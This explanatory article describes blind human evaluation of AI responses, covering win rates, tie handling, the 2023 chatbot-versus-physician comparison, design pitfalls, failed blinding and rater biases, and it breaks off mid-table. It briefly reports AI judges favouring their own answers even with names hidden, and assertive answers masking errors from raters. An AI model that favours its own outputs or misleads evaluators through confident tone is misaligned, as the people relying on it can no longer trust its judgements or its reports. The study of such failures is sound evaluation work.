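# Blind human evaluation of AI responses and the measurement of effects on users

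## What is a blind human evaluation, and what is it used to claim?

In a blind human evaluation of an AI system, people judge responses without knowing which system, or which version of it, wrote them. Developers and researchers use these tests to rank chatbots, choose between two versions of an assistant, and compare a chatbot with human professionals. If people preferred a chatbot's answers, some readers also conclude that talking to it does people good, but the raters don't see what happens to users after they read the answers.

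A *prompt* is the text a person sends to the system, such as a question or a request for advice, and a *response* is the text the system returns. A *rater* is anyone who judges responses, whether or not they sent the prompt. *Blinding* means hiding the source of each response from the raters, usually by removing names and shuffling the order. The rater's verdict is an *output judgement*, and it commonly takes one of two forms. On a *rating scale*, each response gets its own score, say from 1 to 5. In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some comparisons also allow a tie.

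In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 language models in pairs. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymised models side by side for at least three turns, with every message going to both models, and then named a winner or a tie. The raters took part in the conversations they judged, which is not the case in many other evaluations.

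The usual summary of such data is the *win rate*, the share of pairwise comparisons that a system wins, excluding ties. How an evaluator treats ties can change this number substantially. A system with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties has a win rate of 60%, but counting each tie as half a win, as Petrova and colleagues do, lowers the figure to 55%.

Blind evaluations hide the source of a response because a score would otherwise reflect the rater's opinion of the author as well as the text. In an experiment in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated replies to medical questions. They found more empathy in replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of the real author. They gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

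### An invented example: Plain and Warm

In an invented example, a company has two versions of an assistant, Plain and Warm. Both answer the same 40 requests for advice, each from a person who has quarrelled with a friend. Five raters, none of whom wrote any of the requests, read all 40 pairs of responses without knowing which version wrote which. They pick the better response in each pair, with no ties allowed. Of the 40 × 5 = 200 judgements, Warm wins 112 and Plain wins 88, so Warm's win rate is 112/200, or 56%. The *preference margin* δ, the distance from an even split, is 6 percentage points.

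Someone at the company might draw either of two claims from this:

- Readers prefer Warm.
- Warm is better for users.

"Readers prefer Warm" generalizes from five raters and 40 requests to readers and requests in general. The margin is small enough that sampling error, the chance involved in which raters and requests were in the test, could account for some or all of it. Still, the claim is about preference, which the raters did report. "Warm is better for users" is a claim about what happened to the people who had the quarrels, which the raters did not report. A larger panel of raters would strengthen the first claim but do little for the second.

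### From a response to its effect

Suppose one of the 40 requests comes from a woman whose friend has stopped answering her messages after an argument about a cancelled trip. Between the assistant's text and any good or harm it does her lie several steps:

1. The assistant produces a response.
2. She reads it, or reads some of it.
3. She forms a view of it: helpful, say, or cold, or too long.
4. A belief or feeling changes. She may become less angry, or surer that the friend was in the wrong.
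5. She acts on the change by apologising, waiting, or ending the friendship.
6. She lives with the result.

A *downstream effect* is a change in a user's beliefs, feelings, decisions, behaviour or well-being that a conversation causes, so it belongs to the last three steps. The blind evaluation of Plain and Warm records only the responses and the view of a rater who is not the user and has no friendship at stake. Anyone who draws conclusions about the woman's friendship from these data is using the rater's view as a *proxy*, something measured in place of the outcome of interest because it is easier to observe.

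It is a reasonable proxy, because people are more likely to follow advice that they find clear and considerate, and a response that nobody finishes reading can't help anyone. But a response that someone likes can still fail to help at any later step. The woman might admire the response and do nothing, or follow it faithfully and find that her friend takes the apology badly.

When users rate the responses themselves, the stranger is no longer part of this chain, but the later steps are still unobserved. The participants whom Petrova and colleagues recruited also seem to have found some judgements much harder than others. They declared a tie in about 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety. A tie may mean that the two models were equally trustworthy, or that participants couldn't tell from a short conversation.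 Either way, participants often preferred one model overall without choosing a winner on trust, ethics and safety, which people might most want to know about before taking advice.

Much of the evidence on health chatbots goes no further than readers' opinions of the output. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) sorted 286 studies by the role people played in them. In 85 studies, people only rated the chatbot's output or supplied material for comparison, and 52 studies involved no people. The other 149 measured something about the participants themselves, but nearly half of these enrolled fewer than 100 people, and the category can include surveys of attitudes as well as records of behavior.

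### The 2023 comparison of chatbot and physician replies

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2023) is a blind evaluation that comes up often in the medical literature. The team randomly selected 195 questions posted in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. Each question already had a physician's reply. In late December, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the team entered each question into ChatGPT in a fresh session. They removed giveaways such as statements that the writer was an AI, shuffled the order of each pair of replies, and labelled them "response 1" and "response 2".

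Three clinicians from a team of five then judged each pair, for a total of 585 evaluations. They chose the better reply and scored both on five-point scales for quality of information and empathy.

| | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations preferring the reply | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Mean quality (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Mean empathy (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Replies scoring "empathetic" or better | 45.1% | 4.6% |
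| Mean length in words | 211 | 52 |

These differences are much larger than the one in Plain and Warm, where the figure was 56%. Length may explain part of the gap. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%.

The individual cases in the paper are more puzzling than the averages, because the evaluators' preferences don't always match their average scores. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running and asked whether to see a doctor. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored far higher on empathy, but on average they rated the physician's higher for quality of information (4.67 against 4.33). For a question about a lingering cough, two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's reply, even though the chatbot's had the higher average on both scales.

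All five evaluators were coauthors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues list among its limitations. They add that nobody had validated their quality and empathy measures, that the evaluators did not separately check the replies for accuracy or invented information, and that no patients rated the replies. The study also has no data on the replies' effects on patients. For example, the evaluators unanimously preferred the chatbot's answer to a person who had swallowed a toothpick, but it is unknown whether that answer would have calmed the person, sent them to an emergency room, or kept them away from one they needed.

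The 2023 study concluded cautiously that chatbots might help clinicians by drafting replies for them to edit, and that randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool, could show whether patients benefit. Later writers have sometimes been less careful. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports the 45.1% and 4.6% alongside similar findings, pools empathy ratings from four studies into an advantage of about one standard deviation for the AI, and concludes that chatbots can enhance communication between physicians and patients. Ratings of a text's empathy are some evidence for that, but communication also depends on how the patient responds, which the 2023 study did not measure. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, more precisely describes the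 2023 figures as frequencies of evaluator ratings, "not measures of clinical effectiveness or patient satisfaction".

### Reliability and validity

Arguments over a result like this involve both its *reliability*, which is whether it would repeat with other raters or on another day, and its *validity*, which is whether the measurement captures what someone claims it does.

The 2023 finding is fairly reliable, within limits. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large online sample also rated chatbot replies to forum questions above physicians' replies for quality and empathy. The result can reverse with other questions. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues in which both physicians and non-physicians mostly preferred the physicians' replies to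 31 patient messages. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which used complex drug questions from health professionals, the share of responses in which evaluators found wrong information was three to eight times as large for ChatGPT as for physicians. The repeated result concerns short forum replies by volunteers, so it isn't a general ranking of chatbots and doctors.

A measurement can be repeatable without being valid. A computer can count the words in a reply and get the same number every time, but that number doesn't measure empathy. Validity also depends on the claim being made. The 78.6% is good evidence that clinicians like these five prefer these replies, but weaker evidence that patients would. In another study in the review by Hu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues had six clinicians score replies for information quality and empathy, and thirty laypeople score their satisfaction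 with the replies. The laypeople's satisfaction did not reliably follow the clinicians' scores.

The 78.6% is even weaker evidence that patients would fare better, partly because a win rate counts every win equally. Chen and colleagues, also in that review, had oncologists examine GPT-4's draft replies to 100 hypothetical patient messages, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A system could win most comparisons on tone and completeness and still do more harm than good because of a few such answers.

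The distinction between reliability and validity also applies to evaluations without human raters. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents a benchmark in which simulated users talk to ten AI models and another model judges whether certain helpful or harmful behaviours appear. When the developers ran the judge three times on the same conversations, it gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of cases, which is a measure of reliability. On validity, they write that the scores are "not direct measures of downstream effects on users", and that passing a test of supporting people's agency does not mean that a model has made anyone more autonomous.

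### What happened when clinicians used AI drafts

Health systems have since given AI-drafted replies to working clinicians, which lets researchers observe more than ratings. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned the physicians to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who had not joined the study. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with 21.8% more time spent reading messages and 17.9% longer replies, with no clear change in time spent writing.

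In one example from that study, a patient wrote about a knee that had improved and an elbow that hurt. The AI draft raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the opening sentence, about the knee, and told the patient that without an acute injury an x-ray would probably show little and that an examination should come first. A blind evaluation would have scored the whole draft, although the patient read only its first sentence. Clinicians leave many other drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a 19.4% rate of use in audit logs for 75 health professionals in New York. Clinicians in the Dutch hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* used drafts for 58% of replies, but longer reading cancelled out the time they saved on writing.

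In a newer blind evaluation, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source. They expected to spend much less effort editing drafts from two newer systems than drafts from the software the hospital already used. Nobody timed the editing, and given the timings from San Diego and the Netherlands, an expectation of less effort is weak evidence that editing would take less time.

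In some studies, patients or people standing in for them have judged the replies. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 people, who were more satisfied with AI-written replies than with human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that an AI was the author lowered their satisfaction. These respondents were more suitable judges than those in the 2023 study, but they were still judging text, and the messages were hypothetical.

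Evidence from actual patients is harder to find. Richter and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 and found no randomised trial of communication outcomes that met their criteria. Another review, *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, describes one. Wan and colleagues assigned 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres to a nurse working alone or a nurse working with a language-model system. Patients were more satisfied with the system. The trial also recorded what patients did and felt, which a count of raters' preferences does not include. With the system, fewer patients had to repeat questions (3.2% against 14.4%) and fewer showed negative emotions (2.4% against 7.8%).

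## How should a blind comparison be designed?

Warm's win rate of 56% depends on decisions the company made before any rater read a response, such as which requests to use and what to ask raters. Recruiting more raters makes the win rate more precise, but it doesn't correct a mistake made at this stage, such as asking an ambiguous question.

### The claim and the prompts

The design starts with the claim the company wants to defend afterwards. The test could support the claim that adults who read advice about quarrels between friends prefer Warm's first reply to Plain's. This is narrower than "Readers prefer Warm", which doesn't specify which readers or which of Warm's responses. The narrower claim determines who should rate the replies and what the requests should be about. It also makes clear that the test covers only the opening of a conversation.

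The prompts should be a sample of the use that the claim describes. With its users' permission, the company could collect every request about a friendship that they sent in one month and draw 40 at random. Requests made up by employees would be easier to get, but they are likely to be clearer and more complete than real ones. A real user may leave out that she started the argument, or ask two things at once. The company also needs a written rule for excluding requests, such as those that mention violence, before anyone sees the responses. Someone who drops awkward requests afterward can bias the result without meaning to. The more the results vary from one request to the next, the more requests the company needs to draw.

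Narrow samples are common even in research on evaluation itself. *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (Popp, Keck and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of collecting human judgements at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute. All the texts answered one question about a page of the institute's intranet, namely why the institute runs listening tests. The results might have been different for other kinds of question, such as a request for advice after a quarrel.

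### Versions, settings and repeated responses

A provider can change a model without changing its name, so the company has to test one fixed version of Warm and record which one it was. It also has to fix and record the settings, including the standing instructions to the model, any limit on length, and the *temperature*, a number that controls how random the choice of each word is. Popp and colleagues generated their texts over two months and list possible model updates during that time as a limitation.

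Raters should also judge both versions in the same period, because raters can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models that had stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes marking both answers as bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

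The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more as better models appeared, since the same voters became harsher over time. Harder questions could also produce this pattern. The voting records contain no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues had to control for difficulty with tags, but the rise also appeared on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages.

At that rate, the share of rejected pairs would grow by about ten points in six months. A company that scored Plain in spring and Warm in autumn might conclude that Warm was worse when only the raters had changed. If it can't avoid the gap between rounds, it can include some old, unchanged responses in both to estimate the drift. A similar correction to the Arena data, using votes on other unchanged models, cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

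The same version can also answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Popp and colleagues collected twenty responses from each of four models and kept the best and the worst. Luminous Base, which ranked lowest of the four on the leaderboard they had used to choose models, produced both the best-rated and the worst-rated text in one of their methods. If they had collected only one response per model, Luminous Base could have ranked first or last on that question.

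The company drew one response from each version for each request. This is defensible because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel out over 40 requests. Drawing three responses from each version and assigning them to raters at random would also show how much the verdict on each request depends on the draw. Nobody should pick the nicest of the three by hand unless the product does something similar for its users.

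Researchers should store each vote with the exact texts the rater saw. On the public voting page of *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, visitors choose the sloppier of two texts. The older votes lack identifiers for the texts, so they can be used to compare models but not to examine which features of a text led people to reject it.

### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

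Before the raters see anything, someone who isn't rating should remove text that names the source, such as a product name. The same rule should apply to both versions, and the edits should be small. Warm's sympathetic opening may reveal the source to anyone who knows the product, but it is part of what the company wants to test, and without it Warm might be almost the same as Plain.

The order of the two responses can also affect which one raters choose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human preferences, raters favoured the second response over the first by 5.1%. This could mean that people favour what they read last, or that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. If the difference was entirely an order effect, and Warm's response always came second, order would account for about 2.5 points of Warm's 6-point margin.

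Randomising the order removes this ambiguity. In the data used in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), positions were randomised and people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. With only 40 pairs, the company could also balance the order, so that each rater sees Warm on the left 20 times and each pair appears in both orders across the panel.

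It can also check whether individual raters are consistent. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the sides swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. Doing the same for Plain and Warm would add four pairs per rater. If a rater keeps choosing the left-hand response after the swap, their verdicts are weak evidence about the advice.

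### The question and the treatment of ties

The question "Which response is better?" is short, but raters can take "better" to mean better written, kinder, or more likely to save the friendship. The company could instead ask raters which response they would rather receive if they had written the request. If it asked which response would do more good for the person who wrote the request, raters would be predicting the effect on a stranger.

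The company should ask a separate question about each thing it wants to measure. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with real posts from the same platform. For each pair, they said which looked more like the work of a real user, and separately which they would like or endorse. With one combined question, the researchers couldn't have told whether annotators chose an answer because it looked real or because they liked it.

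Definitions don't help if raters never read them. For *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues at Fraunhofer watched people use the rating pages from the study of six methods. Most struggled to find the instructions and definitions. The definitions appeared only when the user hovered over a small icon, and clicking the icon sent the user to the top of the page. In interviews for the same paper, 45% of participants had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", partly because they didn't know what its author had intended.

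The team then redesigned the page for rating scales, and five new people chose the middle rating 33 times, compared with 59 times for the five who had used the old page. The new page also had new labels on the scale, so it isn't clear whether the drop came from the different people, the labels or the rest of the redesign. A simple precaution is to try the page on a few people first and ask them to explain the question in their own words.

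The company also has to decide what a rater should do when neither response seems better. In the test of Plain and Warm, the raters had to choose, so some of the 200 judgements may be guesses. If 60 were guesses and they split evenly, Warm would have won the other 140 judgements by 82 to 58, or 58.6%. A "no preference" button would have let the company separate the guesses from the preferences, although raters may also press it to finish sooner.

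A company that allows ties also has to choose how to count them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares three methods on Chatbot Arena data. For pairs of models near the bottom of the range, leaving ties out gave the most optimistic result, a preference margin of 13.3 points. The margin fell to 10.5 points when each tie counted as half a vote for each side, and to 9.3 when every tie counted against the same model. Counting ties as half votes instead of leaving them out raised the estimated number of judgements needed to detect the difference from 186 to 300.

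*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted ties better than the closeness of the two models' ratings did. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1–3%. A request for advice about a friend is fairly subjective, so the company should expect many ties whichever version is better. It could offer separate buttons for "equally good" and "both bad", as Chatbot Arena does, because the company would respond to those results differently.

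### Registering the analysis

The last step before collecting data is to write down the analysis plan and deposit a dated copy, a practice called *preregistration*. For Plain and Warm, the plan could fit on half a page. The main result is Warm's share of the 200 choices. The company replaces any rater who fails an attention check, stops at 200 judgements, and treats the five judgements of the same request as related. It also separately analyses the requests in which the writer admits some fault.

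Without the plan, someone could check the results for older raters, then for short requests, then for requests from women, until Warm did well in one group. If the versions were equally good and the company tested twenty such groups at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about one false finding.

A team can still depart from a preregistered plan, but readers can then see the change and question it. For *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) preregistered two questionnaires about closeness to a chat partner and a game in which participants could entrust the partner with money. Nearly half of the participants handed over the maximum, which left little variation to analyse, so the team dropped the game. It also based its main analysis on only one of the questionnaires, and reported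 that the other gave similar key results. Both decisions seem reasonable.

### Pairwise choice, rating scales and best-worst scaling

A pairwise choice can detect small differences that a rating scale misses. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had received the same helpfulness score. But a pairwise choice doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. In the *PARIKSHA* evaluation, people still picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they judged that both responses contained invented content. Warm could likewise beat Plain while giving bad advice.

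A rating scale gives each response its own score, so it can show that both are bad. But raters may disagree about what a 4 means, and the Chatbot Arena votes suggest that standards for this kind of absolute judgement also shift over time.

*Best-worst scaling* is a compromise between the two. The rater sees several responses, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), which applies the method to old survey records, explains why four is an efficient number. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. Two choices have settled five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. The score of a response *i* is

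s(i) = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown,

which runs from −1 to 1. A response that appears 20 times and is best in 9 and worst in 3 scores (9 − 3)/20 = 0.3. With only two responses on the page, best-worst scaling is the same as a pairwise choice, so the company would have to show two from Plain and two from Warm.

Popp and colleagues tested these three formats along with a fourth, in which people answered yes, no or "I don't know" to statements about a text's quality. They also tested two other methods, spoken and written comments. Twenty people took part, five for each of the four formats, and all judged the same eight texts. The team then estimated how many people each format would need to compare the texts reliably, and how much it would cost to pay them €12 an hour.

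| Format | Mean time per person | People needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 26 minutes | 13 | €69 |
| Yes or no | 33 minutes | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise choice | 61 minutes | 187 | €2,297 |

GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral's model came last in every format. Luminous Base finished second with pairwise choices, but Llama 2 finished second with rating scales and best-worst scaling. The paper's rank correlations suggest larger differences between formats than this one swap, with no correlation between the model rankings from pairwise choice and best-worst scaling.

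It is hard to know how much of this comes from the formats, because each format had its own five raters. Two groups of five could easily disagree about the middle of a ranking even when using the same format. Popp and colleagues write that five raters per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between the models. The estimates of how many people are needed come from the same small groups, so the contrast between 13 and 187 may also be unreliable.

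The burden on raters also reflects this particular task. Comparing eight texts in pairs takes 28 comparisons, and raters answered ten questions about each, for 280 judgements against 80 with the rating scale. Three of the five people in the pairwise group found this tedious or exhausting, and some raters began to skim. The company has only two versions and one question, so its raters would make 40 choices each, which mostly removes the main argument against pairwise choice. It could add a rating question for each response, such as whether the rater would be comfortable if a friend received this advice, to find out whether the preferred response is good.

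### Single replies and whole conversations

The raters of Plain and Warm read one response to each request, but a user who asks about a quarrel with a friend will often reply to the response. The version that gives the better first response may not be the better one by the end of the conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's response late in a conversation with the same model's response to an equivalent single prompt, and finds that skill in conversation is distinct from skill with single prompts.

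Rankings can also change within a conversation. *UserSWE* (2026) tests AI agents on programming tasks over up to eight turns with a user. Among the four leading agents, GPT-6 Astra had solved the fewest tasks through the third turn but the most by the eighth. A test that stopped after one turn would have ranked the agents differently, although the four finished within six points of each other and results on programming may not apply to advice.

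Longer conversations are harder to compare blind because they diverge. If Warm asks the woman how she feels and Plain asks what she said to her friend, her next message can't be a natural answer to both. Petrova and colleagues sent each message to both models anyway, which keeps the two conversations parallel but makes some turns awkward. The company could instead fix the earlier messages and compare only the next response, though one version would then have to continue from replies it might not have given. It could also let different people talk to different versions and show raters the finished transcripts, but then the users differ as well as the assistant.

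### Outside raters and people with their own problem

Outside raters can judge many requests, and the company can have five of them judge the same pair, but they know only what is in the text. The woman whose friend has stopped answering knows whether this has happened before and whether a long apology would annoy him. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) points out that studies of systems that recommend films and other products often have outsiders read saved dialogues and judge them in place of the original user. This assumes that things like the user's satisfaction can be measured from the transcript.

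Collecting both kinds of judgement about the same conversations can test the assumption. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated the dialogues they had just had, and three outside annotators then answered the same questions as if they had been the user. The company could do this for a few of its 40 requests by sending both responses to the people who wrote the requests. If their choices often differed from the panel's, the 56% would be weak evidence of what users prefer.

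People who judge responses to their own problem can't unread the advice. Someone who has compared Plain's answer with Warm's has read both, so whatever she does about the friendship afterwards can't be credited to either. The side-by-side format therefore can't measure downstream effects, though it can still support claims about preference.

### How blinding fails

A system's style can identify it even when its name is hidden. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained programs to identify which model had written a text. The programs did about as well after another model had paraphrased or translated the text, and stayed well above chance when they saw only a summary. Human raters have no such training, but people who use a chatbot every day may recognise its style.

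In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to medical questions and favoured their own, even though the names were hidden. Revealing the names weakened this preference by only about 8%, so the bias must have come mostly from the texts. People may not behave like this, but the experiment shows that a judge can favour a source without seeing its name.

An evaluator can check whether the blinding worked by asking raters which responses they think an AI wrote. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants rated four anonymous replies to a request for advice, and at the end marked any they thought an AI had written. Asking this last is sensible because asking it earlier would start people looking for clues. A rater who dislikes AI may mark a reply as AI-written because they found it poor, so a link between the guesses and the ratings doesn't prove that recognizing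 AI writing caused the ratings.

The company should recruit raters from outside the product team. An engineer who has spent a month adjusting Warm's opening sentences will recognise them, and may want Warm to win. Someone who wrote the test requests may already have tried them on one version, or have a particular answer in mind. The 2023 comparison of chatbot and physician replies had a similar weakness, because its evaluators were coauthors of the study. The person who assigns the left and right positions shouldn't be a rater either.

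A public voting page has a different problem, because people decide for themselves whether to take part. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and the company brought GPT-4o back within about a day. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two blind. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two responses in each, and learned at the end which model they had favoured.

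To keep the comparison blind, the developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". The site also used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason at length before answering. But these choices changed what people were comparing. Much of the criticism of GPT-5 was about its personality, and telling the models to be brief probably removed some of the difference between them. People saw only short, unformatted answers to somebody else's prompts, so VentureBeat's suggestion that the site had isolated the core experience of using the models seems too strong.

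The results are weaker still as evidence about users in general. A slight majority reportedly preferred GPT-5, but only among people who heard about the test, took it, and posted their results on social media. Someone who had publicly defended GPT-4o and then picked GPT-5 in 14 of 20 rounds might have kept quiet, or might have posted the result because it was funny. The developer's tool had more than 213,000 views, but we can't infer from that how many people voted. The site was probably most useful to each visitor as a test of their own preference.

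Filters can remove some bad votes from a voting page, but they can't make its visitors representative. The *SlopBench* page checks that voters are human, requires a minimum reading time, and limits how fast they can vote. *SlopBench* still treats the votes as exploratory, and it couldn't fully reconcile two of its own vote counts.

### What changes when people know the source

Users of an assistant normally know that they are talking to an AI, so even a perfectly blinded comparison doesn't reproduce their usual situation. Researchers have measured how much this knowledge matters by changing the label on the same text.

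Kleinert and colleagues had 492 German students exchange answers to questions with an unseen partner. Either a person or PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, had written the partner's answers in advance. Afterwards the students rated on a nine-point scale how close they felt to the partner. When the questions were personal and the students believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real people (3.85). After small talk, the ratings showed no clear difference.

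Among students who answered the personal questions, those told that their partner was an AI felt less close on average (3.72 against 4.17), whoever had written the answers. The reported averages imply that the AI and the humans both scored roughly 3.7 under this label. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this claim, but the direct test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was not significant (p = 0.155), so the "only" is less certain than the title suggests.

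The label also led the students to write less to a supposed AI (about 182 words) than to a supposed human (about 198). A blind rater who reads only the partner's side of the exchange would miss this effect.

Studies disagree about whether labelling a model as an AI changes how persuasive it is. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to discuss a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. They introduced the model either as an AI or as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. In the expert group, 45% described their partner in terms that implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change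 the result.

A later experiment on a narrower subject had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 debated them with Claude Sonnet 4. Their confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly 6 points more when they believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The team had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less threatened by a machine.

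Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health, or that people had become warier of chatbots by the time of their study. Another possible explanation is that they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained in that group may have been easier to convince of other things too. Boissin had already cautioned in an interview with Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that her own result didn't rule out source effects elsewhere.

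Beliefs about a particular AI can also affect how people rate it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people rated a model as less persuasive after researchers led them to see it as politically biased. The stronger version of the treatment lowered ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations.

A blind test isolates the text well, but it can be a poor guide to how people will respond to a product when they know its source. The problem is largest in comparisons of AI with humans, because blinding hides a difference that every user would see. Plain and Warm would both carry the same label in use, so the preference between them would survive if the label lowered people's opinion of both equally, but it might not. For example, "I know how much this hurts" could please a rater who imagines a human author and irritate a user who knows that a program wrote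 it. The company can guard against this by telling raters that an AI wrote both responses, while still hiding which version wrote each one.

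## What makes raters prefer one answer?

Raters who don't know which version wrote a response can still see its length and layout, and notice how confident or sympathetic it sounds. Suppose Plain answers the woman whose friend has gone quiet in 70 words, telling her to wait a day and then apologise briefly for her part in the argument. Warm gives the same advice in 150 words, but also says how painful a friend's silence can be, suggests a wording for the apology, and adds that the friend will almost certainly reply. A rater might choose Warm for the sympathy, the wording or the reassurance, or because a longer answer looks more thorough, but the company records the same single vote for Warm in each case.

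Psychologists use the *lens model* to describe how people judge qualities they can't observe directly. Raters infer whether an answer is informative or wise from cues such as length, headings and tone. A cue can be a good guide to quality in one set of answers and a poor one in another.

### Length, lists and refusals

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated how much several cues matter. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people typed a prompt, received answers from up to four language models, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. Their sample has 29,347 responses from 21 models, scored by 1,396 people. They compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't produce the result. Their model is

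rating = α + Σ βₖxₖ + μ + π + ε,

where α is a baseline for the conversation, xₖ is a feature of the response, such as its length, and βₖ is the number of rating points that go with that feature. The terms μ and π account for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

Length had the largest coefficient of the twelve features. A response that was one standard deviation longer, a typical difference within a conversation, scored 5.56 points higher when the other features were equal. The same increase in lists and headings went with a score 1.93 points higher, while the same increase in refusal phrases or disclaimers about being an AI went with a score 2.14 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference. These differences are modest compared with the 52 points between the best-rated and worst-rated answers in a typical conversation.

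The features are also weak predictors of individual choices. Later in each conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening turn to predict which response each person would prefer, and were right in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, where chance would give 50%. Pairs from a single model are a hard test because the two responses are often similar. Predictions that also accounted for which model wrote each answer were right in 65.8% of pairs of opening answers from conversations held back from the analysis.

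The 5.56 points are an association, and lengthening an answer might not raise its score by that much, because nobody in the study made answers longer while keeping everything else the same. Participants may have been rewarding longer answers for containing more facts or dealing with more parts of the question. An answer full of refusal phrases often leaves the person without what they asked for, which would annoy them however politely the model refused. The PRISM answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, so an extra paragraph probably added more to them than it would to a 600-word answer.

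### Confidence and perceived accuracy

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly, or assertively and persuasively, as if they knew the subject well. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Separate groups scored overall quality and assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

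| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
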